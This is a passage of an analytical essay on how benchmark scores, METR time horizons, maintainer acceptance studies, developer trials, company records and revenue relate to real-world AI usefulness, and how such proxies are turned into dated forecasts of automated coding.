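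An imaginary coding benchmark shows how a proxy can rise while the outcome doesn't. Two models each try to fix 100 software problems. The proxy is how many fixes pass automatic tests, and the outcome is how many the project's maintainers accept into the code. The maintainers accept 80% of the tidy fixes that pass the tests, 30% of the untidy ones that pass, and none that fail.

| | Old model | New model |
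|---|---|---|
| Fixes that pass the tests | 50 | 70 |
| Tidy fixes among these | 30 | 18 |
| Untidy fixes among these | 20 | 52 |
| Fixes the maintainers accept | 30 | 30 |

The score rises by 20 points, but the number of useful fixes stays at 30. A forecaster who applied the old model's 60% acceptance rate to the new model's passing fixes would have predicted 42. Prentice's condition fails because maintainers accepted a smaller share of the new model's passing fixes, 43%. If only 10 of the new model's fixes had been tidy, maintainers would have accepted 26, fewer than they accepted from the old model. Statisticians call this combination of a higher score and a worse outcome the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that raises users' short-term engagement but lowers long-term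 retention.

Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed a partial remedy, the surrogate index. The analyst uses historical data to predict the long-term outcome from several short-term measures combined. In the example, the index would be 0.8 × tidy fixes + 0.3 × untidy fixes, which correctly predicts 30 for both models. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the conditions the method requires. No hidden factor may influence both who gets the treatment and how they fare, which random assignment ensures. The treatment must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. The relation between the measures and the outcome must be the same in the historical data as in the new experiment. This last condition is hard to defend for AI, because the historical data always come from older models.

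Few proxies of any kind meet these conditions exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes his criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. How far a proxy falls short, and whether the shortfall grows, matters more to a forecaster than whether it meets the conditions exactly.

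### When developers aim at the score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Selection alone can cause this, without any cheating. Suppose a model's score is its real usefulness plus an amount specific to the test, and the two vary independently. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of many variants, the real share of the winner's lead is on average

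σ_Y² / (σ_Y² + σ_e²)

where σ_Y is the spread of real usefulness between variants and σ_e is the spread of the test-specific part. With 20 variants and both spreads at 2 points, the winner scores about 5.3 points above the average variant, and half of that lead is real. If the developer tries variants that differ more in how well they suit the test, so that σ_e is 4 points, the winner's lead grows to 8.4 points but the real part shrinks from 2.6 points to 1.7. The company reports a bigger gain and ships a less useful model.

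Training can widen this gap further. In METR's January note on the limitations of the time-horizon measure, one of the main researchers behind it pointed out that developers can turn any automatically gradable task into a training environment. To keep a benchmark of such tasks from overstating real performance at all, METR would essentially have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies have. METR's staff also mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two, which may favour the kinds of work where progress is fastest.

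Inflated scores can still be used to forecast progress. If half of every year's gain is real, a straight line fitted to the scores still tracks real progress once its slope is halved. The forecast becomes less reliable when the real share changes, as it probably does when developers start training heavily for a benchmark.

A gap between scores and results can have other causes. People may take time to put a new model to use, which delays the results. Or the scores and the results may reflect different things, which can produce a large but stable gap.

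### More realistic tasks

The smallest step from a benchmark toward real-world conditions is to test models on tasks that are less simplified. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks, those from HCAST and RE-Bench, on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task or resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar pace on both, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

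This looks like a stable difference in what the tasks measure. It gives some support to extending the trend, but only over a narrow range of messiness. All of these tasks were scored automatically, which real work rarely is. Kwa and colleagues did not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work an AI would have to do to automate a software engineer's job.

Another difference is familiarity with the code. On tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took much longer than the maintainers. Agents did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers'. A time horizon is therefore a better guide to whether an agent could replace a capable newcomer than to whether it could replace someone who knows the project.

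The slope can also depend on whose task times the analyst uses. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on Kwa and colleagues' own tasks. SWE-bench's time estimates assume an engineer who already has a few hours' experience with the code. These estimates are shorter than the times contractors took, especially on the easiest problems, which lowers the weaker models' time horizons and makes progress look faster.

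Differences between fields are far larger. METR found fairly similar time horizons for mathematics and software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If time horizons in both fields doubled every seven months, computer use would trail software by three to four years. The METR researcher also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. These figures show that the level of ability differs between fields, but not that progress outside software is slower. The evidence on pace is disputed. In a comment thread on Transformer, one reader thought METR's study of other fields had probably refuted the claim that the exponential trend was confined to software, while another thought the study shouldn't change anyone's view at all.

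METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested more directly whether maintainers would accept a model's code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of a small set of problems, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and found none that a maintainer could have merged without changes.

In a later, larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 pull requests for SWE-bench Verified problems, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and were not told who or what had written any of the code. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although all of them had gone into the projects years before. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, acceptance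 was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project.

The gap between acceptance rates and benchmark scores is well established for these models, although METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. It is much less certain that acceptance rose more slowly than the benchmark score. METR estimated the difference at 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the score.

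Even a real difference of 9.6 points a year wouldn't show that the relation was weakening. If maintainers always accepted half of the fixes that passed, accepted fixes would rise by 10 points a year when the score rose by 20. An analyst has to check whether the share of passing fixes that maintainers accept changes over time, and five models are too few for that.

The reasons for rejection suggest that the tests and the maintainers measure somewhat different things. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many more fixes passed the tests and were rejected only for code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't check. The models also had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise after a review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the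 remaining faults, so part of the gap may close without a new model.

### Controlled trials

A trial can measure what happens when people use a model, which a test of the model alone cannot. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and the developers recorded their time. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. At the time, the best models could solve roughly half of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

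Tools with high benchmark scores had not made this group work faster. The developers knew their projects well and wrote to a standard that automatic tests don't check, so much of the discrepancy may come from the benchmarks and the trial measuring different things. The trial covers one kind of worker and one generation of tools, so it can't show how the relation between scores and speed changes.

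METR started a second trial in August 2025 to find out. METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). The returning developers' result is a 1.45-fold improvement on the first trial's, with a 95% range of about 1.05 to 2.0 if the errors are independent. Over roughly the same period, the best time horizon on METR's suite grew about fivefold, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5.

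METR doesn't trust the new estimates, because the developers who expected most from AI avoided the trial. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. The true speed-up is probably larger than the trial shows, so we can't conclude from the figures that usefulness grows much more slowly than time horizons. The design's problems will also get worse as the tools improve.

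Asking people is easier but less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median speed-up of 3 times and a 1.4-fold to 2-fold rise in the value of their work. They put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027. This would be steady growth, but March 2025 falls within the months when METR's trial found a slowdown, though among different people. METR's own staff, who knew of that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

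Outside software, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work, some with access to language models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. About four people with model access (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so the trial could have missed a benefit just short of doubling the success rate. To detect a doubling from 6.6% with 80% probability, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group.

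The result rules out a very large benefit from those models for novices on the full sequence. It can't show whether knowledge of biology is weakly related to practical success or whether the novices lacked the necessary hands-on skill. It also doesn't cover models from 2026.

### From one company to the app stores

Companies can supply longer records than trials can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests written per active developer then rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09-fold.

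Some of that rise might have happened without AI. Developers began using the tools at different times, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a 46% gain. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly count part of a growing benefit as a company-wide trend.

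The company had made the count a target, so it was an obvious candidate for Goodhart's law. Developers could have split their work into smaller pieces to raise the count, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. New features also increased, but bug fixes increased more, and the data can't show whether AI caused some of those bugs.

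A merged pull request in 2026 had passed a different check from one in 2024, and the count did not reflect this. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews replaced human ones. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some reassurance, but that measure would miss many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain.

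Much of the gain seems to come after a delay, since a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and took about nine months of use to double. He et al. associate most of the gain with accumulated use. But the models improved over the same months, and the company's records don't show who used which model. He et al. also tested for an effect of a fictitious model release in August 2025 and found one as large as the effects of the real releases, so the data can't separate the effect of practice from that of better models.

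Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that, among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain fell, levelled off for several months, and then rose sharply once Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. They favour better models as the explanation, since learning alone would more likely have produced a gradual rise.

The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compares changes in their output. The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete, which suggests code as people type, and for agents that work alongside the developer.

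| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 10% | 20% |

With autonomous agents included, the combined gain reached 180% for commits but only 30% for releases. People tend to adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, which could inflate all these figures. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who had adopted Docker, a tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits, which is much too small to explain the gain from agents.

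Use of the software lagged even further behind. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings they received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with at least ten ratings fell from about 21% to 14%, though their number did not necessarily fall, since 14% of 60,000 is the same as 21% of 40,000. Counting new apps therefore overstates the growth in software people use.

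An earlier stage of adoption shows a similar contrast. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a study that detected AI-written code in more than 30 million GitHub commits. The researchers estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. Faster coding helps less if a person still has to review the code, test it and decide what to ship. METR (2026) uses a formula of the same family to convert faster coding into faster research:

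U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the overall gain, β is the share of time people spent on coding before AI, g is how many times faster they now code, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of about 0.25 between stages of software production, which means extra code is a poor substitute for work at other stages. If σ were also 0.25 for AI research, and coding took half of people's time before AI, coding twice as fast would give 1.35 times the output, ten times as fast would give 2.0 times, and infinitely fast would give only 2.5 times. With a σ of 2, coding ten times as fast would give 5.5 times the output, and the possible gain would have no upper limit. METR doesn't know the right σ for AI research, so it tries a range of values.

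If σ is as low as estimated, the relation between the proxy and results weakens as the proxy rises, which is worse for a long forecast than a constant gap would be. But this assumes that AI stays at the coding stage. Demirer and colleagues found that agents raised pull requests by much more than a model limited to that stage would predict, and they expect the gap to narrow if AI takes over later stages. Their 30-week window may also be too short to show the full effect on releases, which built up gradually.

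### Revenue and research inside the AI companies

Revenue appears to follow the proxies much more closely. The AI Futures Project observed that AI revenue rose roughly tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, which means it doubled about every 4.5 points. When the index launched, a doubling of METR's time horizon corresponded to roughly 5 points.

This observation compares two series that both rose over the same years. The ECI gained about 15 points a year, so anything that grew tenfold a year would fit equally well, including the number of people who had heard of the products. An AI developer can't raise revenue simply by training for a test, as it can with a benchmark score, but revenue measures what customers pay rather than what they produce. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 to $856 in nine months, about twentyfold,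 while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The extra spending may have bought work that pull requests don't capture or benefits that come later, and some of it may have been wasted.

The AI companies' own research is closer to what many forecasters care about. The writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's published results as showing that its agents' time horizon on real research tasks stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026. Between November 2025 and the spring of 2026, METR's estimate of the best model's time horizon rose from about five hours to at least 16 hours. If Naam is right, the benchmark trend carried over barely or not at all to OpenAI's own work in those months.

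OpenAI's later figures cast doubt on whether that pattern will last. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed unaided doubled between March and October. If we fit the same kind of flattened curve as before to the agents' success rates, the 50% time horizon rises from about 35 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. Naam's estimate may differ because most of the improvement came after July, or because it uses different tasks or a different standard of success. The data come from a company's records of its own agents at work, and the mix of tasks can change as researchers hand over harder ones. An unchanged time horizon over six months is therefore weak evidence of a permanent gap.

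### Telling a delay from a permanent gap

While the proxy grows steadily, a delay in outcomes looks the same as a permanent shortfall. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months and some outcome grows in proportion to it but trails by 14 months. The outcome will always be a quarter of what it would be without the delay, just as it would be with a permanent fourfold shortfall and no delay. More years of steady growth would not distinguish the two explanations, but a change in the growth rate would, and so would data on people who keep using the same model.

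| What happens | Delay | Constant shortfall | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy keeps growing steadily | The outcome grows at the same rate, later | The outcome grows at the same rate, lower | The outcome levels off |
| The proxy stops growing | The outcome keeps rising until it catches up | The outcome stops at once | The outcome stays near its ceiling |
| People keep using one model for years | Their output keeps rising | Their output stays the same | Their output stays the same |

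The most useful data would come from following the same teams for several years and recording which model each person used, how long they had used AI, and how much finished work reached users. An analyst could then compare people with equal experience but different models, and people with the same model but different experience. He et al. had data on people's experience but not on which model they used. Companies could go further by giving teams access at randomly chosen dates, or by keeping some teams on an older model for a year or two while others upgrade. Whole teams would have to take part, so that developers couldn't choose which tasks to submit.

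How many years this takes depends on the delay between a change in the proxy and a change in the outcome. If the delay is one year, the analyst has to see the proxy change pace, then wait at least another year for the outcome to respond. One such episode could be a coincidence, so three to five years is a realistic minimum. Repeating METR's maintainer study every year over that period, with the same rules and some of the same problems, would show whether maintainers accept a stable share of passing code.

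Economists have checked surrogate indices by waiting for the long-term results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used short-term data to estimate an experiment's effect on revenue over 18 months, then compared the estimates with what customers actually spent. With more than a month of data, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual spending. But using revenue from the first one to six months to choose which customers to target did no detectably better than the company's existing practice. Early revenue was a worse guide than the index, which is a weighted mix of short-term measures.

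Forecasters could run the same check on AI. In 2026 they would fit an index from benchmark scores, acceptance by maintainers and hours of human help, publish its weights, and record its predictions for finished software or completed research in each later year. By 2029 they could compare three years of predictions with the results. Refitting the weights every year would make the index look better and spoil the test.

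## Turning a proxy into a dated forecast

If a time horizon doubles at a steady rate, working out a date takes one line of arithmetic:

date = start date + d × log₂(h*/h₀)

Here h₀ is the time horizon on the start date, d is the doubling time, and h* is the threshold, the time horizon at which the analyst expects the target to arrive. The analyst can measure h₀ and d, but has to choose h* by judging what a given time horizon would mean in the world.

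The forecaster first defines the target and chooses a threshold on the proxy, including the reliability it requires. The forecaster then has to justify the threshold, pick a growth rate and a curve, and adjust for changes in inputs such as compute and for AI that speeds up AI research. The forecast should be a distribution of dates, published with its assumptions. Costa also wants the forecaster to name the version of the test, the software around the model and the scoring rule.

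### A working month and a working year

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's corrected figures. Kwa and colleagues set their threshold at one month of work, or 167 hours, for two reasons. They cite Richard Ngo's argument that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task would be better than humans at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. They also reason that new employees start to produce value after about a month, so an AI with this time horizon could pick up the background knowledge a job requires.

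Neither reason shows that the threshold should be 167 hours. Ngo's argument concerns all kinds of work, while METR's tasks cover software and research. According to the source Kwa and colleagues cite on new employees, settling in can take from a few weeks to more than a year, so the same reasoning could support a threshold of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Some forecasters have considered far higher values. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wondered whether full automation of coding would need an 80% time horizon of one month or of a hundred years.

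The table gives the dates for each of three thresholds under three of METR's doubling times. These are 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and 207 days for models from 2019 to early 2025.

| Threshold at 50% reliability | Doublings from 12 hours | 89 days each | 131 days each | 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
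| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.4 | November 2027 | September 2028 | April 2030 |
| 200,000 hours (a hundred working years) | 14.0 | July 2029 | February 2031 | January 2034 |

The fastest and slowest doubling times differ by 118 days, and the gap grows with each doubling. The resulting forecast dates are about 450 days apart for a month of work, 870 for a year and 1,650 for a century.

These dates mix two versions of METR's results. METR fitted all three rates before its March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, but the 12-hour starting value dates from after it. If the starting value is 20% too low, every date is too late by about a third of a doubling, or 29 to 67 days. Refitting the two recent rates to corrected data would probably lengthen their doubling times slightly. Both effects are small compared with the differences in the table, but they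 are as large as some disagreements between published forecasts.

### Which choice moves the date most

The middle rate and a threshold of one month give June 2027. Changing one choice at a time shows how much each matters.

| Change | New date | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 89 days | January 2027 | 5 months earlier |
| Starting value half as high | October 2027 | 4 months later |
| Doubling time of 207 days | April 2028 | 10 months later |
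| 80% reliability | April 2028 | 10 months later |
| Threshold of a working year | September 2028 | 15 months later |
| Start from OpenAI's own research tasks | January 2029 | 19 months later |
| Threshold of a hundred working years | February 2031 | 44 months later |

The choice of reliability threshold moves the date most and has the least evidence behind it. The reliability row assumes that the 80% time horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% one. With the elevenfold gap that METR found for Claude Opus 4.5, the delay from requiring 80% reliability would be 15 months. At 99% reliability, the choice of success curve affects the date more than the growth rate does. For Opus 4.5, the 99% time horizon is four minutes under the constant-failure-rate model and seven seconds under METR's logistic curve. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it would reach a working month about four years after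 that model's release in the first case and about six years after in the second.

The row for OpenAI's research tasks starts from a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours in October 2026, estimated from the company's published success rates. The growth rate and threshold stay the same, and only the kind of work used to set the starting time horizon changes.

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 131 days, the time horizon would reach a month in April 2027 and a hundred working years in November 2028, and it would become infinite in September 2029. If each doubling took 10% more time, it would reach a month in August 2027 and a hundred working years in March 2036. The curve's shape therefore matters little for a threshold four doublings away but a lot for one fourteen doublings away, and existing data are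 not enough to detect a 10% change per doubling.

Changes in inputs also affect distant forecasts more than near ones. Suppose slower growth in compute makes the doubling time twice as long from the start of 2028, about when Whitfill and colleagues expect spending growth to slow. The June 2027 date would not change, but the date for a working year would move from September 2028 to June 2029.

AI that speeds up research brings the forecast date forward, but an analyst can easily count this effect twice. A doubling time fitted to recent models already includes whatever help AI gave their developers, so the analyst should add only the further speed-up expected after that period. The AI Futures Project found a mistake of this kind in its own model in 2026. It had treated the current pace of progress as what people would achieve without AI, then added the effect of AI, which made its dates too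 early.

### From a date to a distribution

A simple way to get a distribution is to put a range on each uncertain quantity and multiply. Suppose an analyst is 80% confident that the doubling time will lie between 89 and 193 days, and 80% confident that the right threshold lies between a working month and a working year, or 3.8 to 7.4 doublings away. If both quantities are lognormal and independent, so is their product, and the variances of the logarithms add up:

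σ² = σ_d² + σ_n² = 0.30² + 0.26² = 0.40²

At 131 days per doubling, 5.3 doublings take 694 days, which puts the median forecast at the end of December 2027. The 80% interval runs from March 2027 to April 2029. Uncertainty about the growth rate contributes a little more than half of the variance.

This interval is too narrow to publish as it stands. It leaves out any change in the trend after the start date and any gap between METR's tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues blame for most of their own uncertainty. It also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Even forecasters in the same group may differ on this assumption. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said it had never made clear whether its dates allowed for government intervention, and that its authors had made different assumptions. Its forecasts now apply only if AI development goes as fast as technically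 feasible.

Forecasters usually use their judgement to widen a model's range of dates, to account for what the model leaves out. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's authors, got a 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 from the model and nearly 90% by 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. There are no past forecasts from which to work out how large such an adjustment should be.

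### Forecasts that start from compute

Before there was a trend in task length to extend, forecasters estimated how much compute an AI would need to match people, then projected the growth of developers' compute to find the year it would reach that amount. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, based her estimate of that requirement on the compute it would take to train something like a human brain. She counted better algorithms as additional compute. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), her median date for AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's was 2050.

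Tom Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model took the requirement from the same method and added a feedback loop, in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest. With Davidson's settings, it gave 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data move this to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson assumed.

That revision corrects the proxy's trend, g. The long-run assumption in these models is the rule f, which converts effective compute into human-level ability, and it is still a guess based on an analogy with the brain. Nobody could test it in 2020, and it still can't be fully tested because no system has yet reached the target. Cotra has since moved to METR. In November 2026, after reading METR's report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, she wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's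 safety policy seemed to have been crossed already. Zvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post on the report.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach of 2023 replaced the brain with text. If a model's output is indistinguishable from a person's over a text as long as a scientific paper, the model can presumably write the paper, so the compute needed for this puts an upper limit on the requirement. A model's loss shows how long the text can be. Suppose the loss is ε above the lowest possible value per token. An ideal judge then gains about ε units of evidence with each token and needs roughly

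tokens = ln(odds)/ε

to become confident at the given odds that a machine wrote the text. With the Chinchilla constants, ε shrinks as F^−0.154, where F is training compute. Making the text ten times as long before the judge can tell therefore takes about three million times the compute. The approach depends on the scaling law holding across that whole range, and on indistinguishable text being as good as the work itself.

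Epoch's later model, *GATE* (2025), estimates the share of economic tasks that AI can automate at each level of training and inference compute. In the model, the resulting growth pays for more compute. With median settings, it forecasts human-level AI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. Epoch acknowledges that the model reduces algorithmic progress to a single number, which can't capture savings that differ between small and large models, and that it leaves out the supply and quality of data.

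The AI Futures Project thinks extrapolating compute to the level of the brain has a surprisingly good track record. It points to Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who both predicted around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. But those dates have not arrived yet. The only forecast on its list whose date has passed is Hans Moravec's. In 1988 he predicted 2010, which was wrong, and he later changed the date to 2040.

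### Forecasts that start from task length

Kwa and colleagues used their trend to forecast when AI would reach a one-month time horizon, and their central date was mid-2029. Using only the 2024 and 2025 trend, they estimated a 50% chance that this would happen in late 2026 or 2027, but they had little confidence in that trend because it included only seven leading models.

Keeping the original 207-day doubling time and threshold but starting from Opus 4.6 gives April 2028, more than a year before the original central date. The date is earlier because Opus 4.6 is above the old trend line. Extending the short-run trend into a long-run forecast assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that a month of self-contained software work can stand for a month of a job.

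The AI Futures Project started from the same trend in its December 2025 model. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The forecasters choose the 80% time horizon they think such an AI needs, and the model converts it into a level of effective compute. It then simulates when developers will reach that level, given the growth of their compute and staff and the help they get from AI. The project expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

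The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. When Kokotajlo used a plain exponential and left his other settings unchanged, he got 2034 for the Automated Coder, five years later than with his preferred curve. Also shortening the doubling time to four months brought the date forward to 2030.

The project's dates have moved a long way in both directions. Its model for *AI 2027*, from April 2025, gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for a similar milestone, while the December model gave about 2032. With Eli Lifland's settings, the central path moved five years later, mostly because of changes to the model:

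| Change from the earlier model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| New estimates of parameters, mainly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Compute for experiments also limits progress | about 1 year |

Part of the first delay came from correcting two mistakes. One was a bug in how the earlier model estimated the research speed-up between present systems and fully automated coding. The other was the assumption that if AI doubled research effort, it would permanently double the pace of progress. If new ideas get harder to find, a one-off doubling of effort speeds up progress only temporarily.

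By April 2026 the forecasts were moving earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him when he used it. This was a judgement about f that no time-horizon measurement could have provided. At four months per doubling, the lower threshold moves the forecast about six months earlier.

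Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon paper, objected to this dependence on one number. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he reported that changing the setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can measure time horizons well enough to determine the right setting. The project replied in August, calling the same problem a huge weakness of its original method and giving more weight to a different proxy.

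### Coding speed-up and revenue

That proxy is the coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of programmers at AI companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate the uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no help at all. If this quantity doubles at a constant rate,

months to the threshold = D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

where U₀ is the present uplift, U* is the uplift at the milestone and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

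| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | April 2030 |

The choice of threshold hardly matters here, whereas for time horizons the threshold is a major unknown. Raising this proxy's threshold from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full model, delays the milestone by less than four months. The starting value matters far more than it does for time horizons, and it is poorly known. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's second controlled trial, as something like a lower bound, because METR considers that result too low. The figure of 4 is the average in an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026. The milestone dates from these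 two starting values are more than two and a half years apart.

The evidence for the growth rate is also thin. Anthropic's surveys showed an uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later, so the uplift minus one doubled 3.6 times. The first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so they may not be comparable. Subtracting one also makes the result very sensitive to the first survey. If the true initial uplift had been 1.5, there would have been only 2.6 doublings.

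The AI Futures Project acknowledges that employees probably overestimate the benefit, but argues that a steady bias would not produce so much growth. It slowed the rate to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend on the ECI. Kokotajlo slowed it further to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

One reader raised a more basic objection. However much AI multiplies a programmer's output, the product is zero if the company has no programmers, so a large uplift doesn't show that AI can work alone. Kwa's model makes the point precisely. If people do only the tasks that AI can't, and AI finishes its own share almost instantly, then

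uplift = 1/(1 − f)

where f is now the automated share of the work. An uplift of 20 corresponds to 95% automation, and no finite uplift corresponds to 100%.

The AI Futures Project's forecast reaches 100% automation of coding because it assumes the automated share follows an S-curve that levels off at 105%, and so passes 100% at a finite level of capability. At that level, the same curve with a ceiling of 100% would reach only 95%. The project argues that a ceiling of exactly 100% is unrealistic because it would leave some coding tasks that people always do better. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. The choice of ceiling has little effect on a forecast of faster research, but it is decisive for a forecast of companies without programmers.

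Revenue is the third proxy. The project fits an exponential from the ECI to the annual revenue of the leading AI developer, then guesses the revenue at which coding will be fully automated. Kokotajlo had earlier considered a cruder version without a capability index, in which AI companies' revenue starts at about $20 billion in 2025, grows 4.1-fold a year and reaches $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The project concedes that every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off. For the ECI version, it assumes revenue will grow 5-fold to 7-fold a year, below Anthropic's recent tenfold, because it expects a slowdown soon. Over the long run, it assumes each further ECI point will keep raising revenue by the same percentage, although revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute companies set aside for customers.

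### A model with eight parameters

Kwa's alternative drops the time horizon altogether and has 8 parameters where the AI Futures model has 33. The automated share of AI research follows an S-curve in effective compute:

f = σ((ln(C × S) − ln E)/w)

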